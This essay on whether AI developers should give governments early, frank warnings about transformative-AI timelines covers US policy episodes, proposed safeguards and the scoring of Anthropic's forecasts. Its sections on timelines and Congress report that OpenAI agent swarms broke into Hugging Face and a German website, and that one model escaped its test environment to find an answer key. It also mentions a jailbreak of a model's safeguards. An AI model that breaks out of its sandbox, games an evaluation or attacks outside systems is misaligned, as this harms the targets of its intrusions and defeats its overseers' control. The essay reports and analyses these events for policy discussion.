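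Buchanan replied that a government has to understand what it is doing before it acts. He thought it was consistent to expect the technology soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He argued that chip controls were worth having early because they would buy time and help in almost any future. He also said the AI Safety Institute would give whichever team came next a place to start.

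One reader who commented on the interview thought this showed that the officials had never really absorbed the forecast. The reader argued that anyone who had would see a need for immediate and decisive action, since the companies were openly proposing to upend the balance of power. The objection has some force, but it assumes that a decisive action was available and that officials knew what it was. Buchanan's answer suggests that a developer can persuade an official that AGI is coming and the official may still not know what to do next.

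Biden had issued an executive order asking developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on those with potential military uses. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts that Trump rescinded it on his first day. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won by building rather than "hand-wringing". The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

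### The officials who thought GPT-5 had settled it

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. That weekend David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and one of the three officials who had signed the Action Plan, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong".

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces Sacks's argument that the pessimists had wrongly predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He said that the leading models instead scored about the same on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising in areas such as coding or mathematics. He granted that progress was strong. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he also allowed that the situation could change,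 but for the moment he was glad that five American companies were competing vigorously.

These are fair reasons to doubt that one company had begun to pull far ahead of the rest, but they have much less bearing on when AGI will arrive. Five evenly matched companies could all reach it in 2028. And if a take-off starts only once AI can do AI research largely by itself, both believers and sceptics would have expected close competition in the summer of 2025.

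Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who had attended Altman's demonstration in January, went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post quoted in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*. The idea could not have been proven wrong by then, because Anthropic's earliest date was late 2026 and Altman had given himself until January 2029. A weak model in August 2025 was a reason to lower the odds somewhat, but GPT-5 was not a good measure of OpenAI's best model. The commentator Prinz pointed out that OpenAI had given the name to a cheap, fast model, while it had a stronger one that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

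OpenAI deserves some of the blame for this. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name GPT-5 for a bigger advance, and predicted that policymakers would feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI. Officials had been given dates but not told what to expect before then, so they judged the forecast by the most prominent thing they saw, a model's version number.

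Sacks had not softened his position by the following January. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reported that he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with deliberately abandoning the race.

### Mythos

The administration changed course in the spring of 2026, and most accounts attribute this to a single model, Anthropic's Mythos. The model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that Anthropic let only about 50 other companies use it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* and Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) both credit Mythos with the change. Platformer also reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called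 Wall Street executives together to warn them about the model, according to an Associated Press report cited by Tech Jacks Solutions.

By May officials had drafted an executive order under which the government would review advanced models before their release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* describes the order as a compromise between two factions. Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross considered Mythos a national security emergency, while Sacks and his allies in venture capital considered it an asset to protect. Bessent also complained privately that the work was going too slowly, as Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*.

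Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on Thursday 21 May but cancelled because he feared that oversight would make the United States lose its lead over China. Sacks had phoned him that day to object, and Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, made similar calls. Outsiders cannot tell whether China was the president's own worry or the argument his callers found most effective.

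He signed a revised version twelve days later. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence and contains no forecast.

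Observers disagreed about who had won. One analyst, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, noted that the main change from the abandoned draft was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, and called the order a fairly major win for the administration's safety faction. The think tank CSIS drew the opposite conclusion in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*. The choice of test matters more than the number of days for judging what warnings achieve. The order would not cover a system that could take over most AI research but was mediocre at hacking, although many of the short timelines are about when AI will be able to take over that research.

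There is fairly good evidence that a demonstrated capability prompted officials to act. They had heard forecasts for more than a year and mostly disregarded them, but they acted within weeks of seeing Mythos. Their response focused on hacking, and the most insistent official was the one responsible for the banks.

Two things complicate this. Sacks, the administration's main opponent of oversight, had left his White House post in late March, shortly before the alarm about Mythos gave officials a reason for oversight. He could still phone the president, as he did in May, but he no longer worked at the White House while officials wrote the draft. Wiles had also met Amodei in person some weeks before the order was due. If Amodei repeated his forecast to her, it may have led her to see Mythos as the first of several shocks rather than a one-off. No public account of the meeting settles this.

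Earlier forecasts may also have helped by prompting the government to assemble people who could examine a model. The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute because it expected something like Mythos, Anthropic asked Trump's officials to keep it, and the Action Plan gave it the job of testing for cyber risks. This is probably the best argument that the warnings achieved something. But Trump chose the National Security Agency to decide which models were dangerous, and the institute's parent agency got only a consulting role.

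### The June directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reason. It understood that officials had learnt of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had examined the technique and found that it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

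An unnamed senior official gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's unwillingness to address the problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a third explanation, that the officials were not very frightened and were pursuing a nearly year-old feud over the limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of its models. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders cannot check its stated grounds. A reported weakness in a particular model was at least the immediate trigger, but it is unclear whether it was the actual reason.

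When Anthropic released Fable, it warned that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a general jailbreak eventually. The warning did not make officials more tolerant when someone reported a narrow jailbreak. Other developers will have noticed, and some may conclude that it is safer to admit less.

Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. Sacks had worried in May that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory. By 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), was arguing that this had already happened in practice. The voluntary framework was finished in early August, but the administration kept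 it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether developers are asked what they expect to build next or only what they have built.

### Congress

Congress had more reason for alarm about AI in September 2026 than ever before, but it did very little. News had emerged that summer that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 4 September, Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and that the company had known for weeks. For *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) asked people on Capitol Hill whether they planned to respond. The usual answer was, in effect, a polite no. Twenty representatives had asked the Speaker for open hearings, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative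 Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Irwin could find no committee preparing a hearing and expected no bill to advance.

Irwin attributed Congress's inaction more to timing than to disbelief. The Senate was in recess until the 14th, the House had one working week left before November, and members had elections to fight, a budget to pass and a war with Iran to think about. That is convincing for September, but it does not explain why Congress had failed to require tests of advanced models in the sixteen months since Altman gave senators a deadline for AGI, when it had more time and no election was so close.

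She was slightly too pessimistic about hearings. On 30 September, the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and had resigned partly to speak more freely. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. Neither Altman nor Clark had given Congress a forecast that combined a milestone, a probability and a date.

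In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) spent more of his five minutes on the Hugging Face attack than on the forecast, and used the attack to explain the forecast. The attacking swarm had about a thousand agents, and automated research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger. He asked for much more openness from the companies, since OpenAI had given outside investigators six days on its premises and let them examine only one of several incidents. He also asked that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of their computing power devoted to AI research from around half to perhaps a tenth.

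The earlier requests for a hearing were all about the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably explains the hearing better than any timeline does. A viewer who commented on the testimony singled out the chairman, Josh Hawley, for his interest in making companies legally liable for harm. Liability is a natural remedy for a legislator responding to an incident, because he can support it without predicting what will happen in 2028. Kokotajlo thought liability was insufficient because it comes after the damage.

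The day before the hearing, Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Any of several events could have prompted it. The agents' break-ins had been in the news for weeks, OpenAI had just released Astra, and Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for developers to slow the pace. Their calls were a warning from developers about what was coming and may have had a large influence, but they came in the same month as the other events, so the effects can't be separated.

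## Why warn governments early and frankly?

Governments need early warning because building a testing agency or protecting a data centre from foreign spies takes longer than the two months in which they can write an executive order. Officials mostly disregarded the forecasts of 2025 and then acted within weeks of seeing Mythos, but a developer that therefore kept its timelines to itself and waited to show officials its models could leave them too little time for this slower work.

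### Preparations that take years

Protection against theft is probably the clearest reason to warn governments early. A state that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without having paid to build it. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025), a playbook for an imaginary developer, considers what would keep out the best-equipped state hackers. Some of the protection has to be on the chips, so chipmakers must design and harden it before production starts. Government agencies have to help test the defences by attacking them, because they have years of practice at breaking into companies and keep advanced techniques to themselves. Clymer is not a security expert, but on the advice of people who are, he concluded that this collaboration cannot "wait until the last minute".

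Bowman expects that once developers' models are visibly close to improving themselves, developers will need protection against top-priority attacks by the most advanced states. That might mean cutting research computers off from outside networks, which would make ordinary work much harder. One commenter on his checklist thought this would be too late and wanted the protection in place as soon as AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold.

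Testing bodies also take time to build. The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, so the government had more than two years to hire and train people before Mythos appeared. It could also draw on the National Security Agency's experience with hacking. No agency has comparable experience measuring how far AI has automated AI research. When METR tried to measure this at Anthropic in 2026, its specialists needed months, even with privileged access.

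Labour policy takes even longer to change. Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic would publish monthly reports on how AI is changing work, as "an early warning signal for significant change and disruption". A labour ministry could learn from these reports that disruption has begun. But a new system of unemployment insurance needs legislation, and a ministry that starts drafting it only after the first bad month will be years late.

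Delay raises the chance that transformative AI arrives before governments have prepared. The hypothetical developer described earlier, in January 2026, put the chance of transformative AI at 20% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2031. If officials start a three-year security programme at once, they finish at the end of 2028, and the chance that transformative AI arrives first is about 27%. If they wait two years for clearer signs, the chance is about 42%. Officials can weigh those 15 percentage points against the cost of starting a programme that may turn out to be premature. For someone whose median forecast is 2080, the same delay adds very little risk, so the argument from lead time depends on how good the forecast is.

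The case for early warning also assumes that officials would use the time. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser, expected transformative AI soon but had no detailed plan for it. By the autumn of 2026, several lists of proposals that he could have used had been published. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, assessed their letter and made 23 recommendations. The last is that countries with national AI institutes should work together on risk-management guidelines and technical verification methods.

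GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* followed on 28 September. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. The paper's many co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They want governments to develop ways of verifying international agreements before they need them, to make it possible to shut down dangerous research experiments, and to write emergency plans for cyberattacks, mass job losses and loss of control over AI. Olson (2026) reported their worry about lead time under the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

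Clymer was less hopeful about how officials would respond. He thought the political will to require strict security might appear less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous, so he wanted research on how to add such security quickly. His playbook puts raising awareness first but also plans for what to do in case that fails.

### What officials cannot see

Around March 2026, AI systems completed 1% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision. By August they completed 26%, according to GovAI, which took both numbers from the company. Even a thorough and honest briefing in March would have given an official a reassuring number that was badly out of date by the end of the summer. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the change as it happened, which is the best reason for developers to volunteer information.

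Developers have begun to publish such figures, but they choose which ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Seen alone, that figure suggests that research is nearly automatic, while the 26% seen alone suggests that people still do most of it. Both figures can be right because writing code is only part of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a wider set of measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run, and how much the company uses AI agents relative to what it spends on human labour. In a September statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI had already argued that disclosing particular risks and incidents was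 not enough, and that the public also needed to understand how the most capable systems were driving research inside the laboratories.

Outsiders still get only occasional views of that research. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*, Perrigo (2026) called an October report "a rare look" at how companies are pursuing this goal. The most thorough examination came the next month, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR much unpublished data and let it state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

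That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors but a weaker one to keep it from governments, although governments leak too. Officials who see only the public version know no more than rival companies do.

The assessment also led to a disagreement over whether Anthropic had already reached its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the company's policy, this threshold is met when its overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest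 sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic appeared to have met both conditions already. Cotra works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

An official who wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research will therefore find two conflicting answers, "soon" and "already". The clearest statement came in a document for investors, possibly because securities law obliges companies to tell them about important risks.

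The gap between what insiders know and what officials know could grow. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have come to doubt whether it would be safe to release the strongest models they have built. People inside the companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The voluntary review under Trump's June order happens only in the 30 days before a wider release, so it would not cover a model that a company never plans to release. Officials could therefore miss the systems they most need to know about.

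It is less clear how much insiders understand about the future. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, that only some observers take AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is on the way. The argument that developers should warn governments because they know more is therefore stronger for measurements than for dates. Officials could not learn elsewhere what share of a developer's research AI does unaided each month, whereas a forecast of "2028" would add an informed guess to the many guesses already available.

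### Who should decide

Even if a government were no better than Anthropic at deciding how fast to automate AI research, it would have a better claim to decide, because the people who would lose their jobs or their safety can vote it out. Bowman takes a similar view. He wrote that developers lack the expertise, authority and legitimacy to deal with society-wide effects alone, and should support and inform the responses of governments and civil society.

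This argument holds even if the forecast is wrong or officials are unwise. A patient is entitled to hear a diagnosis even if the doctor expects a foolish reaction. So evidence that officials responded badly in 2025 and 2026 does little to refute the argument.

In his checklist, Bowman hopes that once AI is broadly superhuman, the largest decisions will pass to institutions with democratic legitimacy. But he also expects that by then the company developing it will probably have made its most important decisions. If both happen, elected governments will inherit the results of choices they had no part in. To share in those choices, they would need to know about them much earlier, during what he calls the preparation stage, while the best models still fall short of transformative AI. A commenter also argued that when officials do take charge, they will probably ask the developers what to do,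 so someone needs to have worked out a plan beforehand.

In the document that Axios described in May, Anthropic asked whether developers and the government might together turn "dials" to slow the spread of AI in particular parts of the economy, much as central banks restrain inflation. Legislatures give central banks their mandates. A legislature could also grant or refuse AI companies a mandate, but only if its members know that someone may soon want to slow the spread of AI in this way.

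The argument from legitimacy has limits. American officials answer to American voters, but transformative AI would affect everyone, so briefing officials in Washington does nothing for people in Germany or Kenya. Telling the president privately may not do much for American voters either. A government's right to decide also doesn't settle how confident a developer must be before it speaks. If a few researchers privately put the chance of transformative AI next year at 2%, legitimacy alone is not enough to show that they must tell the White House.

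### What developers stand to gain

Warning governments early is also in developers' own interest. A government that first learns about an AI system from a disaster may seize the company or use whatever legal power is most readily available.

*The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) describes an Axios report from October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They were also hurrying to educate members of Congress. Apparently they believed that no regulation could pass yet, and wanted to influence the rules that politicians would turn to after the first catastrophe. OpenAI said that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Herbst took part of this account from another outlet's summary, so the details are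 uncertain.

If the account is right, self-interest has led the companies to issue warnings, but it has also given them a reason to shape what they say. An executive who wants to influence future rules will tend to emphasise the dangers that his preferred rules would address, so Congress would get true information but a lopsided picture of the risks.

The events of 2026 give little support to the idea that frankness protects a company. Anthropic had been more explicit about its forecast and fears than its main competitors, yet it had to switch off two models in June, while OpenAI only had to limit access to its new ones. Officials may have acted clumsily because they did not understand what they were dealing with, in which case more frankness would have helped. According to other accounts, the cause was a feud over military uses of AI, which no forecast would have settled.

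A convincing warning might even cause a government takeover. If officials believed that one company would soon control a system that could decide wars, they would have a strong reason to take it away. A developer that cared only about its independence might therefore prefer to stay silent, so self-interest is not a reliable motive for candour.

### What the playbooks ask for

People were advising developers on this well before the letters of 2025. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build AGI should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with all 50 statements in the survey, including one that a company should notify the appropriate government bodies before deploying a powerful model. The result is useful mainly as history, because GovAI chose the respondents for their expertise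 and because notice of a finished model comes much later than a forecast.

Later advice went further, though most of it still avoided dates.

| Source | What the developer should do | Who should hear it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI's survey, 2023 | Give notice before deploying a powerful model | Government bodies |
| Bowman, 2024 | Build "well-calibrated" forecasts of dangerous capabilities | Mainly the developer itself |
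| Bowman, 2024 | Turn clear evidence of an emerging risk into a simple, rigorous demonstration | Policymakers and other people without technical training |
| A reader's comment on another 2024 list of actions for developers | Explain its view of the risks and help prepare for emergencies | Policymakers |
| The same comment | Publish forecasts of when models will have particular capabilities | Everyone |
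| Clymer, 2025 | Explain the extreme risks, how prepared we are and what remains to be done | The public |

Bowman wanted forecasts chiefly so that Anthropic could plan its own tests. A company has to test for a dangerous ability before the ability appears, and a good forecast shows how far ahead to test. His checklist doesn't include briefing officials on when transformative AI will arrive, which is surprising, given that he assumed it would probably come within the decade. Officials who could see the forecasts used to schedule those tests would learn a good deal about what the company expected.

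His other proposal has held up better. He argued that people who study future AI mostly have to speculate, and that as soon as a risk shows up in a real model, making it obvious to non-specialists is worth considerable effort. Mythos made such a risk obvious to the Treasury Secretary, though nobody designed it as a demonstration.

Clymer is the most emphatic. He thought Magma should spend most of its safety resources on preparation before AI greatly speeds up its own development. Raising awareness of risks should be the first priority, ahead of getting AI systems to do safety research and ahead of extreme security. Within governance and communication, he called speaking plainly about extreme risks the "lowest hanging fruit". The message he had in mind was that developers would plausibly create vastly superhuman AI within four years, and that it could overpower humanity as easily as a modern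 army would defeat an 18th-century militia. In early 2025 he could find no AI company that was saying this and explaining what it implied.

Clymer held these rankings loosely and presented the playbook as an informal summary of a worldview. Under the playbook, Magma is supposed to warn everyone about extreme risks while improving its own AI as fast as it can, so officials may reasonably wonder how seriously the company takes those risks. Clymer recognized this problem and suggested that pausing could later make Magma's warnings more credible.

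The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has likewise asked developers for planning and transparency. But only the reader who left the comment explicitly asked for both a direct approach to policymakers and published capability forecasts. The comment is a short list of suggestions under someone else's post, and the reader did not specify what form the forecasts should take.

### Can a warning come too early?

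In a 2023 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that some companies present raising governments' awareness of AI as important, but that he was less excited about it. He worried that governments might do harm if they became involved too soon. He also urged companies to avoid hype and acceleration, so that the world would have longer to prepare.

There is a sensible reason to wait. First impressions last, and officials who hear about transformative AI before anyone knows what to ask them to do may settle on the wrong goal, such as beating China. They may also write rules that fit current models but are hard to change later.

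Commenters on the 2024 list argued over a version of the same question. One thought that telling a government agency about safety concerns would be a small burden on a company and probably good for the world. But it could backfire on the company, for example if officials responded by merging the developers into a national programme to build more powerful AI faster. The commenter also mentioned leaks and damage to the company's reputation. The reader who had proposed the forecasts replied that the information officials most need, such as test results for dangerous abilities, would do little harm if it leaked, and that companies could leave out algorithmic secrets. This reader thought the main downside for companies was that safety regulation would become more likely, which people who favour such regulation are unlikely to see as an objection.

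Another participant argued that a company that knows it is responsible, and has thought hard about the matter, may be right to disclose less than outsiders would like. The reader answered that no existing company deserved that much trust. A simpler problem is that officials cannot tell a responsible company that keeps quiet from an irresponsible one.

Clymer's point about security is a more practical reply to Karnofsky. If only intelligence agencies know how other intelligence agencies break in, a developer that keeps the government at a distance until late will have weak defences when it most needs strong ones. A company could limit early involvement to a few security specialists, without asking a president to promote AGI.

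Karnofsky's worry has also lost much of its force since 2023, when developers still had some choice about whether politicians would pay attention. By the summer of 2026 the US government was deciding who could use particular models, and officials were going to intervene whether or not anyone briefed them. If developers stay silent now, officials will rely on what they hear from investors, rivals and the news. Karnofsky's caution still applies to what a developer says. A developer that tells officials "AGI is two years away and China is close behind" invites the premature reaction he feared. It would do better to say "AI now does a quarter of our research unaided, and nobody in government can check that figure", which at least gives officials a useful first task, finding a way to check it.

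## How accurate are developers' forecasts?

AI developers' forecasts of what their models will do within a year or so have been slightly too optimistic, but more accurate than those of most outsiders. Their forecasts of transformative AI are harder to judge because few include both a date and a definition. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast includes both, which makes it the best test available. As of early December 2026, the period it covers has only just begun, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right.

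### Four conditions and two deadlines

Anthropic's most demanding condition for powerful AI is intellect that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. There is a strong case that AI has reached this level in mathematics. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Todd adds that in September it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, although formal validation could take several years.

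Nobel winners also choose which problems are worth working on, and AI appears weaker at that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the AI Futures Project's model of AI development to match recent progress. In the typical run, AI in September was as good as a median human researcher at judging which experiments to try. Biology and engineering are harder to assess, since discoveries there usually depend on experiments as well as thought. Even if AI has also reached Nobel level in computer science, that makes two of the four disciplines Anthropic listed, not most of them.

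The second condition is the ability to use every digital interface that a person can, including audio, video, a mouse and the internet. OpenAI's agents gave alarming evidence that AI can use the internet when they broke into Hugging Face, a separate company. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the model exploited unpatched software flaws and escaped from its test environment to look for an answer key there. AI has probably met this condition as Anthropic's letter states it. It is unclear whether AI has met the stricter version in Amodei's essay, because a model that is good at breaking into servers may be clumsy with ordinary office software.

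The usual evidence for the third condition, independent work over hours, days or weeks, is METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at 50% success. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. By July, METR's benchmark was saturated, so it could no longer show whether the best models could work independently for days or weeks.

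AI also performs worse on work inside companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. So AI can work alone for hours, and perhaps for days on a well-specified task, but probably not for weeks.

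The last condition, control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections, is the vaguest. Anthropic did not name a task the model must complete, and a model that can write commands for a networked machine already controls it in some sense. Depending on how strict the judge is, meeting the condition might require anything from operating a single pipetting robot to running a laboratory for a month.

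A lenient judge could therefore tick three of the four conditions today and a strict one could tick none.

The deadline is uncertain too. The forecast window in Anthropic's web post closes in the first half of 2027. The one in its formal letter closes at the end of that year, unless "as soon as" means it has no end date. Anthropic published both in the same month, but if powerful AI arrives in September 2027, the post will have been wrong and the letter right. This could easily happen, since Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will meet a somewhat higher bar than Anthropic's before 2028, surpassing top human experts at virtually all tasks.

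### Greenblatt's test

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, tried to make the forecast testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Working from Amodei's description, he reasoned that powerful AI could do three things:

- carry on AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of most companies or laboratories, in most relevant fields;
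- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously cannot do any of these at the start of July 2027, he would call the forecast false.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, though he thought systems at least this capable were more likely than not within ten years. Anthropic had forecast it without giving a probability, so he assumed the company meant about 50%. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a forecast, because he knew of no other AI company with an official one.

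He doubted Anthropic's date mainly because it required progress far above the trend. METR's figures suggested that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of about 16 hours with 50% success, and tasks of about three hours with 80% success. That is far short of automating all the engineering in an AI company, which he thought might come one to four years before powerful AI. He had some sympathy for the reply that AI had barely been able to do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier, so the trend lines were short and another 18 months might bring just as large a change.

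He then worked out what 2026 would look like if Anthropic was right. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, and shortened its timetable to about 60% of the original.

| Month | If Anthropic was right | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most day-long tasks | METR's benchmark gave about 12 hours, which Greenblatt's rule of thumb converts to six hours of a company's own work |
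| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks | Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says overstates the gain |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take many months | In August AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering | No developer had announced this by early December |

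The timetable continues with the automation of all AI research in February 2027 and powerful AI in March.

AI has fallen well short of this timetable on individual tasks, but it has also exceeded some of Greenblatt's own expectations. The trend he relied on implied a three-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measured slightly more than that for Mythos on 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. He also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be around $100 billion by May 2027, but Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed that by July 2026.

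The overall pace of research is more favourable to Anthropic. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

In his essay, Greenblatt guessed that engineers who worked ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. Taken literally, this conversion and METR's estimate would mean that Anthropic's engineers had already sped up by much more than the fivefold he had tentatively forecast for September. That is hard to believe when AI still does only about a quarter of the work unaided. Perhaps his conversion was wrong, or AI now helps a lot with parts of research other than engineering. METR's estimate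 could also be too high. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. News coverage left out most of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

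Greenblatt had also written in advance that if the timetable held through June 2026, he would raise his probability for early 2027 to perhaps 15%. The timetable did not hold for tasks, so the web post will probably turn out to be wrong, though the letter is much more likely to be right.

Anthropic's later statements make its forecast harder to score. Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the same view. In January 2026, Amodei moved his earliest date to about 2027 without ruling out a much later one. Greenblatt had asked the company to make predictions about the months in between and to admit openly if the main forecast failed.

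### What a single forecast can prove

If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, that single result would be very weak evidence that Greenblatt can forecast AI and Anthropic cannot.

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

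| | Anthropic, if it meant 50% | Greenblatt, at 6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful AI has not arrived | 0.25 | 0.0036 |
| Powerful AI has arrived | 0.25 | 0.88 |

If powerful AI failed to arrive, that would be only weak evidence for Greenblatt's view over Anthropic's, even though his forecast would be much closer to the outcome. Non-arrival has a 94% chance if his view is correct and a 50% chance if Anthropic's is, so it favours him by less than two to one. An official who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should afterwards give his about a 65% chance of being correct. An arrival would be much stronger evidence, favouring Anthropic by about eight to one.

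A forecaster's score on a single question depends heavily on luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 20%. A careful forecaster says 20%, and a lazy one says 50%, as he does about everything. Their scores are the squared errors of their forecasts, so lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, the careful forecaster gets 0.04 and the lazy one gets 0.25. If it does happen, as it will 20% of the time, the careful forecaster gets 0.64 and the lazy one still gets 0.25, so the worse forecaster gets the better score.

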